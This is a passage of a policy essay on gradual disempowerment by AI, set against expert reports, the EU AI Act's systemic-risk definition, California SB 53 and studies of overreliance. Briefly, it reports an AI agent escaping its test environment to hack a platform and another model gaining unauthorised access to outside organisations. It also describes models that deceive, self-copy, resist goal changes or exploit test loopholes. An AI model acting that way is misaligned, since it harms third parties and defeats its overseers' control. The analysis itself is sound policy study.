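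Bengio and colleagues ask how displaced workers would earn a living and whether inequality would grow. They expect institutions to influence the outcome, for instance through policies that encourage companies to develop AI that creates new tasks for people. Kulveit and colleagues ask why institutions would still want to do this. A government that no longer relied on workers would have less reason to adopt such policies just when workers needed them most. Bengio and colleagues' labour section does not consider this possibility, so it includes the second element of the claim but not the third.

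The chapter on resilience helps less than its title suggests, because most of its detailed examples concern biological attacks, cyberattacks and synthetic media. It does suggest that AI could strengthen public administration by taking on work when officials are overwhelmed and by helping governments operate at "unprecedented scales and speeds". It also says AI might let citizens contribute to decisions continuously, which would increase their influence if governments acted on what they said.

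Kulveit and colleagues describe much the same gain in efficiency as a reason states would reduce human involvement in government. Both descriptions could be accurate. A benefits office that uses AI may answer applicants in minutes instead of weeks, and the state may also need far fewer of the officials who could object to an unjust rule. Bengio and colleagues do warn that governments could misuse AI for surveillance and social control, but the argument by Kulveit and colleagues also applies to governments that use AI to provide better services.

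Separating the parts also hides how a remedy for one problem can worsen another. The resilience chapter lists unemployment insurance among possible responses to job losses, and it would help people who had lost their wages. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the state to replace lost earnings shifts the burden from the economy to politics. The state would gain economic leverage over its citizens as they lost their own leverage over the state. Unemployment insurance may still be a good idea, but its effect on people's political influence also needs attention, and neither the labour section nor the resilience chapter discusses it. The fourth element consists of such connections, so a reader cannot recover it by adding the sections together.

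The defender can also point to the report's scope. Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left broader social effects to others, including the UN's scientific panel. They also said that the loss-of-control section covered only the active form, so it is fairer to say that they left the claim out of that section than that they reduced it to something else.

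However, the limit on scope does not explain their choices in the autonomy section. A companion app does not need the most capable model available, while AI that could replace people in most of the economy would have to be far more capable than the systems the report describes. The available evidence is a more likely explanation. Researchers can test whether a doctor's skills decline after a few months of using AI, or ask several hundred people why they talk to a companion app. They have no comparable way to test whether a government is losing its reasons to serve its citizens, and a report that synthesises published research tends to cover more of what researchers have been able to study.

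## The view that official bodies were right to claim less

Official writers may have been right to leave out much of the 2025 argument. An expert report has to summarise evidence, and nobody has much evidence of a whole society losing influence in the way that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A law has to specify what somebody must do. Critics have also found gaps in the argument, which a government would take on if it adopted the argument in full.

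### What an expert report can say

Bengio and colleagues describe the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* as a synthesis of existing research, and they drew on work that appeared before December 2025. Kulveit and colleagues had released their paper only in January 2025, so other researchers had had little time to test it. Members of the report's writing group also disagreed about the idea. Besides Douglas, Duvenaud and Kasirzadeh, the group included Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, who had published a sceptical response to the paper.

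The report makes its most explicit judgement in the four sentences it devotes to how individual losses of autonomy might together harm institutions and society. Bengio and colleagues call these possibilities "highly speculative" and say researchers lack empirical methods to detect or measure them.

Gradual disempowerment is hard to measure. One study in the report found that clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after a few months of using it. To show that a health service had become less accountable as a result, a researcher would need information that nobody has: how many hospitals had the same problem, whether regulators and patients could still spot mistakes, and what would have happened without AI.

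However, Bengio and colleagues used the words "highly speculative" for the idea of individual losses adding up. The main argument of the 2025 paper is about employers and treasuries no longer needing people, whatever happens to those people's skills. Bengio and colleagues did not assess that argument, though they might well have called it speculative too.

The experts' mandate does not rule out uncertain dangers either. They chose to focus on emerging risks because scientific understanding of them is weakest, and they accept modelling exercises and theoretical analysis as evidence about risks from future AI. The report includes four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. It also contains eight pages on active loss of control, although the experts judged that AI systems at the time could not cause it.

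A defender of the report can answer that researchers can test for active loss of control. They can check in a laboratory whether a model recognises a test or exploits a loophole, but they cannot run a similar experiment on an institution such as a treasury. This is a good reason to give gradual disempowerment less space. It does not explain why the report never describes how institutions might stop needing people.

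### What a law needs

A legal duty needs someone who must comply and a test of whether they have complied. Suppose a parliament banned companies from "contributing to gradual disempowerment", and an accounting firm then replaced twelve clerks with an AI system. The firm's effect on the public's influence would be too small to measure, and its competitors, its clients and the system's developer would also have contributed. A judge would have no sensible way to decide whether the firm had broken the law.

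Bengio and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem for ordinary AI harms. Victims may struggle to trace a harm to a specific design choice, and developers, application builders, deployers and users all share responsibility. The experts also point out that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. So the features that make such a law hard to write are also reasons not to leave the matter to companies.

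Legislators usually deal with diffuse harms by regulating something measurable that contributes to them. A fuel tax does not require proof that a particular driver changed the climate. The token tax in *Position* would work similarly, since an AI firm would owe it whether or not anybody had lost influence. Gradual disempowerment can therefore be the reason for a law whose articles regulate something narrower. This is a sound reason to keep the broad claim out of the articles, but it does not apply to expert reports, which impose no duties.

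### The causal steps that critics find missing

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticises the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh as technologically deterministic, meaning that technology follows its own course and society merely adjusts. In both scenarios, feedback only makes matters worse.

Jedlička argues that societies also produce negative feedback, which slows or reverses a change, and that the scenarios neglect several processes that could produce it or send events in another direction:

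- People act on their interpretation of events. A false rumour can bring down a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money. In the same way, it may matter less whether AI caused a company's layoffs than whether the public blames AI for them.
- People organise and fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička imagines a future conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry and people who have lost theirs to it.
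- Early decisions can fix a technology's course. The British parliament settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks in 1846, and decisions about AI could have similarly lasting effects.
- Countries differ. The EU, China and the United States have different institutions and rules, so disempowerment might advance in one and stall in another.
- People respond to AI companions in opposite ways. Some become attached to them, while others resist anything that seems to threaten their freedom, a response that psychologists call reactance.

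The paper's title refers to a sudden social change that people cause because they expect extremely powerful AI, before such AI exists. A prediction of disempowerment could then prove false because it led people to prevent disempowerment.

This objection succeeds against a confident forecast. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and Jedlička acknowledges that they expect AI-enhanced security forces to prevent a revolution. But Kulveit and colleagues say little about who would resist, or why resistance would fail in every country. Until somebody explains this, official bodies should not present the outcome as likely just because incentives favour it.

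The objection is a much weaker argument that gradual disempowerment could not happen. Some of the processes on Jedlička's list could even contribute to it. An early decision can lock in a bad arrangement, and people attached to AI companions may defend the companies that supply them. The machine-breakers are not a reassuring precedent either, because the government sent soldiers against them and they lost. Later workers won more by striking, but strikes worked only because employers needed the workers.

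Jedlička's partial answer is that if people act on what they expect, they may act while employers still need workers and armies still need soldiers. This is the most valuable point in the critique, but the outcome then depends on whether people recognise the danger early enough. Official reports are one way they can learn of it, so the argument is an odd reason to leave the danger out of those reports.

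Jedlička also qualifies the critique, accepting that some paths may end in disempowerment and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. Events might even follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

### Whether people owe their influence to being useful

Some sceptics doubt a more basic assumption, that people would lose their influence if nobody needed their work. Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that people could lose all their wages and still own the companies and machines that produce everything. AI could invest their money for them. If AI systems somehow earned their own income, governments could tax it and give the proceeds to people. People would still choose which films, songs and news to pay for, which would give them some control over culture.

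Davidson therefore expects power to become concentrated among a few people rather than lost by humans altogether. In notes described as rough, Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

If this is right, Kulveit and colleagues overstate how far the process would go, but it would still be very bad for most people. Davidson notes that only a small fraction of people would own the capital, and finds the 2025 argument much more convincing as an account of how everyone else could lose influence. A citizen with no wages and no shares would depend on whatever the government chose to pay. A citizen with shares would still need the government to protect those shares, and could not go back to work after losing them, as people can today.

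Political scientists have not settled how ordinary citizens gained influence. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* offers a hypothesis that fits the 2025 argument well: industrialisation brought workers together in cities, where they could organise and strike, while governments came to depend on their taxes and their willingness to fight in wars. But according to the essay, there is "no single accepted theory" of which developments caused democracy.

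A rival explanation is that the rich have more reason to accept democracy when they have less to fear from the taxes a majority might impose, for instance because inequality is low or because everyone has become wealthier. AI could make a country both much richer and much more unequal, so this explanation doesn't clearly predict what would happen to its democracy.

Norway is another reason for caution. It was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it has remained one despite a large oil income. Established institutions can evidently survive when a government gains a source of money other than its citizens' work. But Norwegians still have jobs, pay taxes and staff their own government. Every modern state has needed most of its people, so past cases can test only parts of the argument.

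### Whether institutions served people to begin with

Kulveit and colleagues assume that the economy, culture and the state are already "fairly aligned" with what people want. A critic can object that they offer little support for this assumption, and that many institutions served people badly long before modern AI.

Some evidence supports the objection. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published an analysis of 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002. They found that average citizens had little independent effect on policy once the analysis accounted for economic elites and organised interest groups. Other scholars dispute this interpretation, partly because rich and average Americans often want the same policies. But if Gilens and Page are right, average citizens had little say over policy even when the government depended heavily on their work and taxes.

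This weakens the 2025 argument without refuting it. A government that ignores most of its citizens' opinions may still keep them healthy enough to work, and it could stop if it no longer needed them.

The objection is stronger as a warning about what to blame on AI. If a researcher found in 2040 that voters had almost no effect on policy, this would not show that AI was the cause, because the same might have been true in 2002. Official writers would therefore be right not to attribute every sign of lost influence to AI. But they would have less reason to be reassured, because institutions that already respond poorly to the public are less likely to correct a new problem.

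### The cost of waiting for evidence

The report that calls the accumulation of harms highly speculative also explains why governments may have to act on weak evidence. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work or cause harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

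Acting early can do harm. Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, points to a large body of research, going back to 1954, in which statistical predictions outperformed human judgement in some fields. A rule that kept people in charge of all decisions in those fields might lead to worse diagnoses for some patients.

Waiting for better evidence is harder to justify if a loss of influence could become permanent. Suppose officials think there is a 5% chance that people are losing influence, and they could prevent it now with a measure that would itself do 1 unit of damage. If the loss does 2 units of damage a year and officials can reverse it at any time, the expected damage from waiting five years is 0.5 units (5% of 10), so waiting is better. But if the loss becomes permanent during those five years and does 1,000 units of damage in total, the expected damage from waiting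 is 50 units, so acting now is better.

This reasoning needs a limit, because almost any measure looks worthwhile if the assumed catastrophe is large enough. Nobody has shown that the loss would be permanent, either. The argument is therefore stronger for measures that are cheap and easy to withdraw, such as collecting data on who makes important decisions, than for a ban on automation.

Davidson draws the opposite lesson from the slow pace of the danger, arguing that people will understand the problems better as they emerge and can then respond more effectively than they could today, perhaps with the help of AI. This is a reasonable argument for waiting if people keep the power to respond, but Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose it along the way. The argument therefore depends on whether clear warning signs would appear while people could still act on them. The lack of methods for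 detecting such signs is a reason to develop some.

### Marking the claim as uncertain or replacing it

Official writers can show restraint by stating the whole claim and admitting how weak the evidence is. They could write, for example, that governments might have less reason to serve their citizens if AI did most of the work, that experts disagree about whether this would happen, and that nobody yet knows how to measure it. Or they can replace the claim with one that has better evidence, such as that people who rely on AI may lose some of their skills.

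Weak evidence, missing causal steps and doubts about where influence comes from are mostly reasons to express the concern with less certainty, not to discuss a different problem. A minister who reads that skills may fade might pay for more training, but would have no reason to ask what happens to a government's priorities when it no longer needs most people's taxes. The minister might also assume that experts had considered the larger danger and dismissed it.

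Replacement makes sense in the articles of a law, which must set duties that courts can enforce. It may also make sense in a two-page summary, where a speculative warning beside well-documented harms such as fraud could make readers doubt both. Bengio and colleagues had more room in their report of about 150 pages. In one of its discussions of evidence gaps, they described how individual harms might accumulate, called the idea highly speculative and said what research was missing. They could have done the same for the possibility that institutions will stop needing people.

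## Does "systemic risk" in law cover harm that no single model causes?

A ban on gradual disempowerment itself would be almost impossible to enforce, but legislators could give regulators a term broad enough to cover it. In the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, the most likely such term is "systemic risk". Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the definition mentions effects on society as a whole. But the definition also ties these risks to what advanced models can do, whereas gradual disempowerment could come from thousands of organisations adopting many different models, each of which works properly.

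The wording probably covers harm that several advanced models cause together, but probably not harm that cheaper, older models could cause just as well. No court has ruled on either point, and enforcement has so far dealt with very different problems.

### The definition clause by clause

The definition is in Article 3(65) of the Act, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page publishes alongside the Act's other definitions. It has four parts:

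- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.
- It must have "a significant impact on the Union market", meaning the EU's shared market for goods and services.
- That impact must come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole".
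- The risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the company that trains a model, through the firms that build products on it, to the people who use them.

The second part fits political harm poorly. Read literally, it counts an effect on society because that effect has an impact on the market, yet a country's market might thrive even if its citizens had lost their say over government. The wording probably reflects the Act's legal basis, which is mainly the EU's power to regulate its market. A regulator could still argue that a handful of companies running a country's ministries would affect the market.

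The Act gives examples of systemic risk in a recital, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110* page. They include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and negative effects on democratic processes. The recital also lists dangers that international discussions had already identified, such as weapons development, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". The last example is a chain reaction that affects "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". This resembles the fourth element of the 2025 claim, but the chain reaction starts with "a particular event", and gradual disempowerment does not need one.

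The duties are in Article 55, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces as amended in July 2026. They apply to companies whose models have high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the Commission can designate other models with equivalent capabilities or impact. These companies must test their models, protect them against cyberattack and report serious incidents. They must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources".

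Only this last duty is likely to matter for gradual disempowerment. The Act defines a serious incident by outcomes such as a death, serious damage to property, an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. But a ministry that lawfully replaces its staff with AI over ten years might never cause such an incident.

### The narrow reading

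A company's lawyer would probably point first to the word "specific". If a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, the definition excludes any harm that much weaker models could also cause.

In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who drafted the EU's guidance for these companies call the link to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the Act's definition of systemic risk. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and they urged the Commission to announce that it would apply the duties only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

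The narrow reading causes a particular problem for slow harms, because the most advanced models keep improving. Suppose that in 2027 only those models can decide disability claims as well as an experienced official. The risk of replacing those officials is then specific to high-impact capabilities. By 2029 a cheap model may do the job equally well, while the most advanced models can do harder work. Replacing officials would then no longer count as a systemic risk, just when most governments could afford to do it.

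An explanation by the European Commission partly supports this reading. It describes systemic risks as large-scale harm from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", but adds "other models that have an equivalent impact". This gives regulators some room to follow a harm as it spreads to cheaper models. They would first have to show that a particular model had such an impact, which is difficult if that model contributes little to the harm.

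### The broad reading

The phrase "the society as a whole" must add something to a list that already includes health, safety, security and fundamental rights. It could plausibly cover harm to people's collective influence over their government, since that could happen without injuring anyone or violating any one person's rights.

The definition also refers to "models" in the plural. If ten models can each run a tax office, the risk of replacing tax officials is specific to a capability that all ten share, and no company can escape the definition by pointing to the other nine. The plural alone would not win a court case, because legislators often use it for no particular reason. The references to reach are better evidence. Reach depends on how many people and organisations use a model, and Recital 110 states that systemic risk grows with both reach and capabilities. Article 55 likewise covers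 risks from a model's "use", as well as from its development and sale.

A company could still object that nobody can reasonably foresee gradual disempowerment, given how little evidence there is. The Act weakens this objection somewhat by defining risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, so a very severe harm may deserve assessment even if it is unlikely. The objection would be stronger against a demand for costly mitigation than against a demand for assessment.

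The broad reading is more convincing in allowing several models to cause a systemic risk together, though the narrow reading makes a better case that the risk must depend on advanced capabilities. These points are compatible, because many models can contribute to a harm that still depends on advanced AI. However, the definition contains only part of the 2025 claim about gradual disempowerment. It covers harm to people collectively, and its references to use and reach could cover the replacement of people. But it does not mention irreversibility or explain why institutions would stop serving people.

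### What companies must assess under the Code of Practice

Companies can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to show that they comply with Article 55. Its safety and security chapter sets out how a company should identify systemic risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable, and reduce those that are not. The Code also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a risk that it leaves optional could still fall under the Act.

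According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, every company that signs this chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code's definition of loss of control describes the active kind, in which people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, perhaps because it deceives them, copies itself or resists changes to its goals.

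Harmful manipulation is a little closer to gradual disempowerment, because the Code describes it as including the distortion of large populations' beliefs. But it still involves influence that someone or something exerts strategically. If AI gradually came to write most of a country's songs, news and political commentary because audiences liked the results, culture could drift away from human influence without any manipulation.

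Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* says that policymakers have to act without a shared understanding of "loss of control", even though the term appears in both the EU Code and a Californian law. The Code does define the term for its own users. This definition makes their tests easier to design but leaves out passive loss of control.

Companies must also look for systemic risks beyond those four. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the broad types they must consider: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and societal well-being. Examples include harm to democratic processes, and the Code also mentions economic security and concentration of power. A company lists such risks, examines their nature and sources, and then decides which are systemic.

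Gradual disempowerment could enter the assessment here. The features that the Code treats as contributing to a systemic risk include cascading harms and harms that are difficult to reverse, which correspond roughly to the fourth and fifth elements. Companies must also consider a broad range of information, including evidence about similar models, what they learn from monitoring their own products, and anything relevant that the Commission's AI Office or its scientific advisers tell them.

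In a recital, Samwald and colleagues go further by recognising the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess, and by stating that companies should consider the "extrapolation of current adoption rates" when they identify systemic risks. A company that did this seriously would have to ask what happens if ministries and employers keep adopting its models at the present rate, which is close to the question Kulveit and colleagues ask.

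But a company that doesn't want to ask this question can easily avoid it. The Code says to resolve doubts about its lists in light of Article 3(65), which defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The company could conclude that weaker models would displace people anyway, and leave displacement off its own list.

### What changed between the drafts

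The list of compulsory risks became shorter over successive drafts of the Code. COMMUNIA's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) shows that the first draft had a section called "Taxonomy of systemic risks". Its main list had six headings, including large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from March 2025, had four. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample safety framework based mainly on the third draft, and the framework's four headings match those in the final Code.

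Neither list had a heading for society's dependence on AI or for people's loss of political influence, so the shortening did not demote gradual disempowerment. The drafters did move discrimination to the risks that companies merely consider, even though it can harm millions of people. A simple program that scores loan applicants can discriminate, so it is hard to argue that the harm is specific to the most capable models. A proposal to add the displacement of officials to the compulsory list would face the same difficulty once ordinary models could do the officials' work.

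### Ten models and one civil service

Suppose an EU country with 100,000 civil servants replaces 80,000 of them over eight years with AI systems built on ten advanced models from ten companies. Each model accounts for 8,000 of those posts. The systems obey ministers, make fewer mistakes than the officials did and answer citizens faster. But ministers no longer depend on tens of thousands of officials who could refuse an unjust order.

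One of the ten companies now has to assess its model. It has signed the Code, so it begins with the compulsory risks. The model does not resist shutdown, manipulate anybody or help to build weapons, so these tests raise no concern.

Next the company considers other risks to society. The Code suggests market analyses and forecasts of general trends for gathering information. A company that used these methods to study public administration would soon find the other nine suppliers and could see that the total was heading for 80,000 posts. It would then ask whether the risk depends on high-impact capabilities. If only the most advanced models can do the work, it does. If an old and cheap model could do most of the work, the company has a respectable legal argument for taking the analysis no further.

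Suppose it carries on. It now has to decide how much of the effect to count, and three answers are possible:

1. It could count what would change if it withdrew its model. The other nine companies would probably take over the contracts, so the answer is close to zero.
2. It could count its own share, which is 8,000 posts.
3. It could count the combined effect, which is 80,000 posts.

The Code refers to risks "stemming from the model", which does not settle which method to use. The choice matters because if all ten companies use the first method, each can truthfully report that it makes almost no difference while the country loses four-fifths of its officials. The third method avoids this result and makes more sense for a harm to society as a whole, but it would make each company answer for decisions made by its competitors and the government.

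Mitigating the risk is even harder. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not help when every request is ordinary official work. If the developer declined further contracts, competitors would simply take them.

The AI Office is better placed than any of the companies because it could send all ten the same request for information and add up the answers. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has said that such requests and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory from August 2026, according to Agence Europe. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page describes the rules that followed, which cover how companies must open their models to evaluation, how the Commission appoints independent experts, and how it runs proceedings that may end in a fine. The Commission also has a scientific panel of 60 experts who can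 alert the AI Office to systemic risks. The Commission says their fields include "emergent systemic risks".

Even then, the companies might not know the answer, because a ministry may buy its software from a contractor that uses several models and switches between them every month. The AI Office would probably have to combine the companies' figures with statistics from the ministries.

The AI Office also could not use its powers to make the government rehire its officials. The Office could fine a company for failing to assess a risk, or require it to reduce one, and in a serious case the Commission could restrict a model's sale. But the decision to do without the officials belongs to ministers, who may be satisfied with it.

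### Two meanings of "systemic"

The *International AI Safety Reports* use "systemic risk" differently, to mean a risk that comes from the wide use of AI across society, whichever models people use. The 2025 edition's chapter on systemic risks discussed labour markets and the danger that many organisations would depend on a few companies' models and fail at the same time. The country with ten models would be an ordinary example of this kind of risk, even if all the models were cheap and out of date.

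The expert reports and the EU Code differ even though Bengio chaired both the reports and one of the groups that drafted the Code. The Code had to follow the Act's definition of systemic risk, whereas the reports did not.

The shared term can mislead. Probably no company is managing the job losses that the expert report calls a systemic risk. But a minister who reads that report, and then hears from officials that EU law obliges companies to manage systemic risks, could easily conclude that some company must be.

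The Commission's advisers have used the broader sense. In November 2026, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* carried a joint statement by the EU's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group. They warned that individuals, organisations and societies were becoming more dependent on AI, and that "new forms of societal and strategic dependency" were emerging as AI spread through government and public services. They wanted stronger safeguards for deployments that are hard to reverse.

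The statement is only advice, but it describes the dependence of a whole society far more directly than the Code. Some of its remedies address a different kind of dependence: the advisers want Europe to rely less on AI companies and non-European suppliers, and to build up its own technical expertise. But a European company could replace the country's 80,000 civil servants as thoroughly as an American one. For legal protection, they recommend enforcing the AI Act, so the limits of the Act's definition would apply to their proposal too.

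### California's single incident

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, excludes slow harms. It requires large AI developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

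Nothing in the ten-model example would meet these conditions. It contains no incident, and losing a job or a say in government is neither an injury nor damage to property. The law requires only that a model "materially" contribute, so the obstacle is the single-incident condition rather than the number of models.

The condition makes it fairly easy for a developer to tell which dangers it must plan for. The EU's definition is vaguer, and a company can argue about almost every part of it, but it leaves open a possibility that California's legislators ruled out.

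### What the EU has enforced since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August*, names the Code's four compulsory risks and threats to fundamental rights as examples of the large-scale harms that companies must address. It also mentions public concern about AI "acting outside human control". Its examples do not include effects on society as a whole.

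Within weeks, the Commission asked leading developers for information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. Attention then turned to two incidents from the summer: an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, model monitoring and self-improving AI.

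Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the OpenAI and Anthropic cases the first test of the new rules. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed to January. The Commission replied that it had only requested information and was still assessing the answers, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

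These cases are about active loss of control, with identifiable victims and a date on which something went wrong. It makes sense for a new regulator to start with them. But the Act's scope is uncertain even here, where the harm is obvious. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and some lawyers argue that the Act therefore doesn't cover the tests. Yet Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk.

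The research exemption would not protect the ten companies in the example, because they have already sold their models. Their case would also be hard to start, because the AI Office would receive no complaint from a hacked company and no incident report. Its staff would have to look for the problem themselves. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, while the Code's drafters had recommended 100 for the safety unit alone. The drafters also complained that it was "nobody's job" there to scan frontier AI developments and consider what they meant for the Office.

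Part of the current enforcement could help. Virkkunen said in October that the requests for information also covered "monitoring how models are used". The AI Office could ask companies to include in this monitoring how much of a government's work their models do and whether officials could still take that work back.

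## Does individual overreliance add up to collective loss?

Officials who worry about dependence on AI often describe it as an individual mistake, in which a person trusts a system more than its performance warrants ("overreliance") or accepts its output without enough scrutiny ("automation bias"). Researchers can measure such mistakes and have found some. But people could lose their collective influence even if everyone trusted AI exactly as much as it deserved. Individual dependence matters more later, because a society that has lost the skills to do a job will find it harder to take that job back from AI.

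### Overreliance in official guidance

A leading example is the Generative AI Profile in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. Organisations use the profile voluntarily. It dates from July 2024, and an unofficial tracker, *NIST AI 600-1*, lists no revision since.

One of the twelve risks the profile defines, "Human-AI Configuration", covers people who rely on AI too much, show automation bias, become emotionally entangled with a system or treat it as human. It also covers "algorithmic aversion", which means distrusting a system that deserves more trust. NIST therefore wants people's trust in AI to match its performance, which doesn't always mean delegating less.

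In a footnote, NIST suggests how organisations might group the twelve risks, using categories partly derived from the 2024 interim scientific report. Human-AI Configuration, which includes overreliance, falls under "misuse by humans", alongside help with chemical and biological weapons. The group for societal risks contains data privacy, environmental harm and intellectual property. NIST says this is only one possible grouping and that some risks belong in several groups. Still, an organisation that followed it would look for overreliance among its users and not in society.

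The agency stayed close to individual cases because it limited the profile to risks with existing empirical evidence and excluded "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems". It did recognise some risks that go beyond a single organisation, such as effects on labour markets and an "algorithmic monoculture", in which many employers or lenders use the same model and so make the same mistakes at the same time. Its definition of Human-AI Configuration includes none of these wider risks.

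The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) describes two forms of automation bias that researchers first observed in aviation and similar work. People overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, or they act on the system's wrong advice. The 2025 edition used research on automation bias to support its warning about passive loss of control, so the strength of that warning depends a good deal on what this research can show.

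### An error that a manager can measure

The term "overreliance" appeals to officials because it describes a mistake that can be counted and traced to a person. Suppose a benefits officer reviews 100 recommendations from an AI system, 20 of them wrong, and approves 8 of the wrong ones, missing 40% of the errors. A manager can compare that rate with another officer's, redesign the review screen or offer training, and then measure again.

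Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used this measure in a randomised experiment with 2,784 people in the United States, recruited online. Participants checked greenhouse gas figures against tables in company reports. Each saw ten tables, each with a suggested figure "according to the AI". The researchers wrote these suggestions themselves, which let them control where the errors were.

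They varied three conditions at random:

- whether anyone who rejected a suggestion had to enter the correct figure;
- whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong;
- whether the most accurate tenth of participants would earn a bonus of £0.75.

They then scored everyone on the other seven tables, four of which came with a wrong suggestion.

People who had to enter the correct figure let more errors through, presumably because accepting a suggestion was less work. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% against 66% for the others. Bengio and colleagues report the missed errors but not the accuracy, which makes the extra work sound more harmful than it was. Neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions made a meaningful difference.

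Participants who liked AI missed more errors than sceptics did. This finding is less certain, because Beck and colleagues surveyed the attitudes of only 1,230 participants and could not assign attitudes at random. Participants caught 82% of the typos, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. Some of them probably accepted a wrong figure because they did not know the rule, and would have made the same mistake without AI. The experiment cannot test this, because every participant received suggestions and was told that they came from an AI.

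Paid online participants may also behave differently from professionals, because they earn more by finishing quickly and have no stake in the answer. Among the studies reviewed in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), those that gave experts a realistic task from their own work found much weaker automation bias, or none.

Overreliance was also rare in a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). Eight pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. In 12 observations, or 0.2% of the total, a pathologist gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one. In another 81, the pathologist agreed with a wrong AI diagnosis but had also been wrong without AI. AI improved diagnoses more often than it made them worse. A hospital with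 these results would have little overreliance to correct and a good reason to use AI more.

### What happened to doctors' skills

The tumour study that Bengio and colleagues cite concerns a slower effect, the gradual loss of skills. They report a 6% drop in detection, but the original paper shows a much larger fall, of six percentage points.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,443 colonoscopies at four Polish centres. Nineteen experienced doctors performed them all without AI, 795 before the centres introduced it and 648 afterwards. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This is a relative drop of about 21%, a figure also given in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*

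The study was observational, so AI may not have caused the whole fall. The two groups of patients differed somewhat in age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for this, but other differences or seasonal variation could have contributed. The plausible range for the fall is also wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

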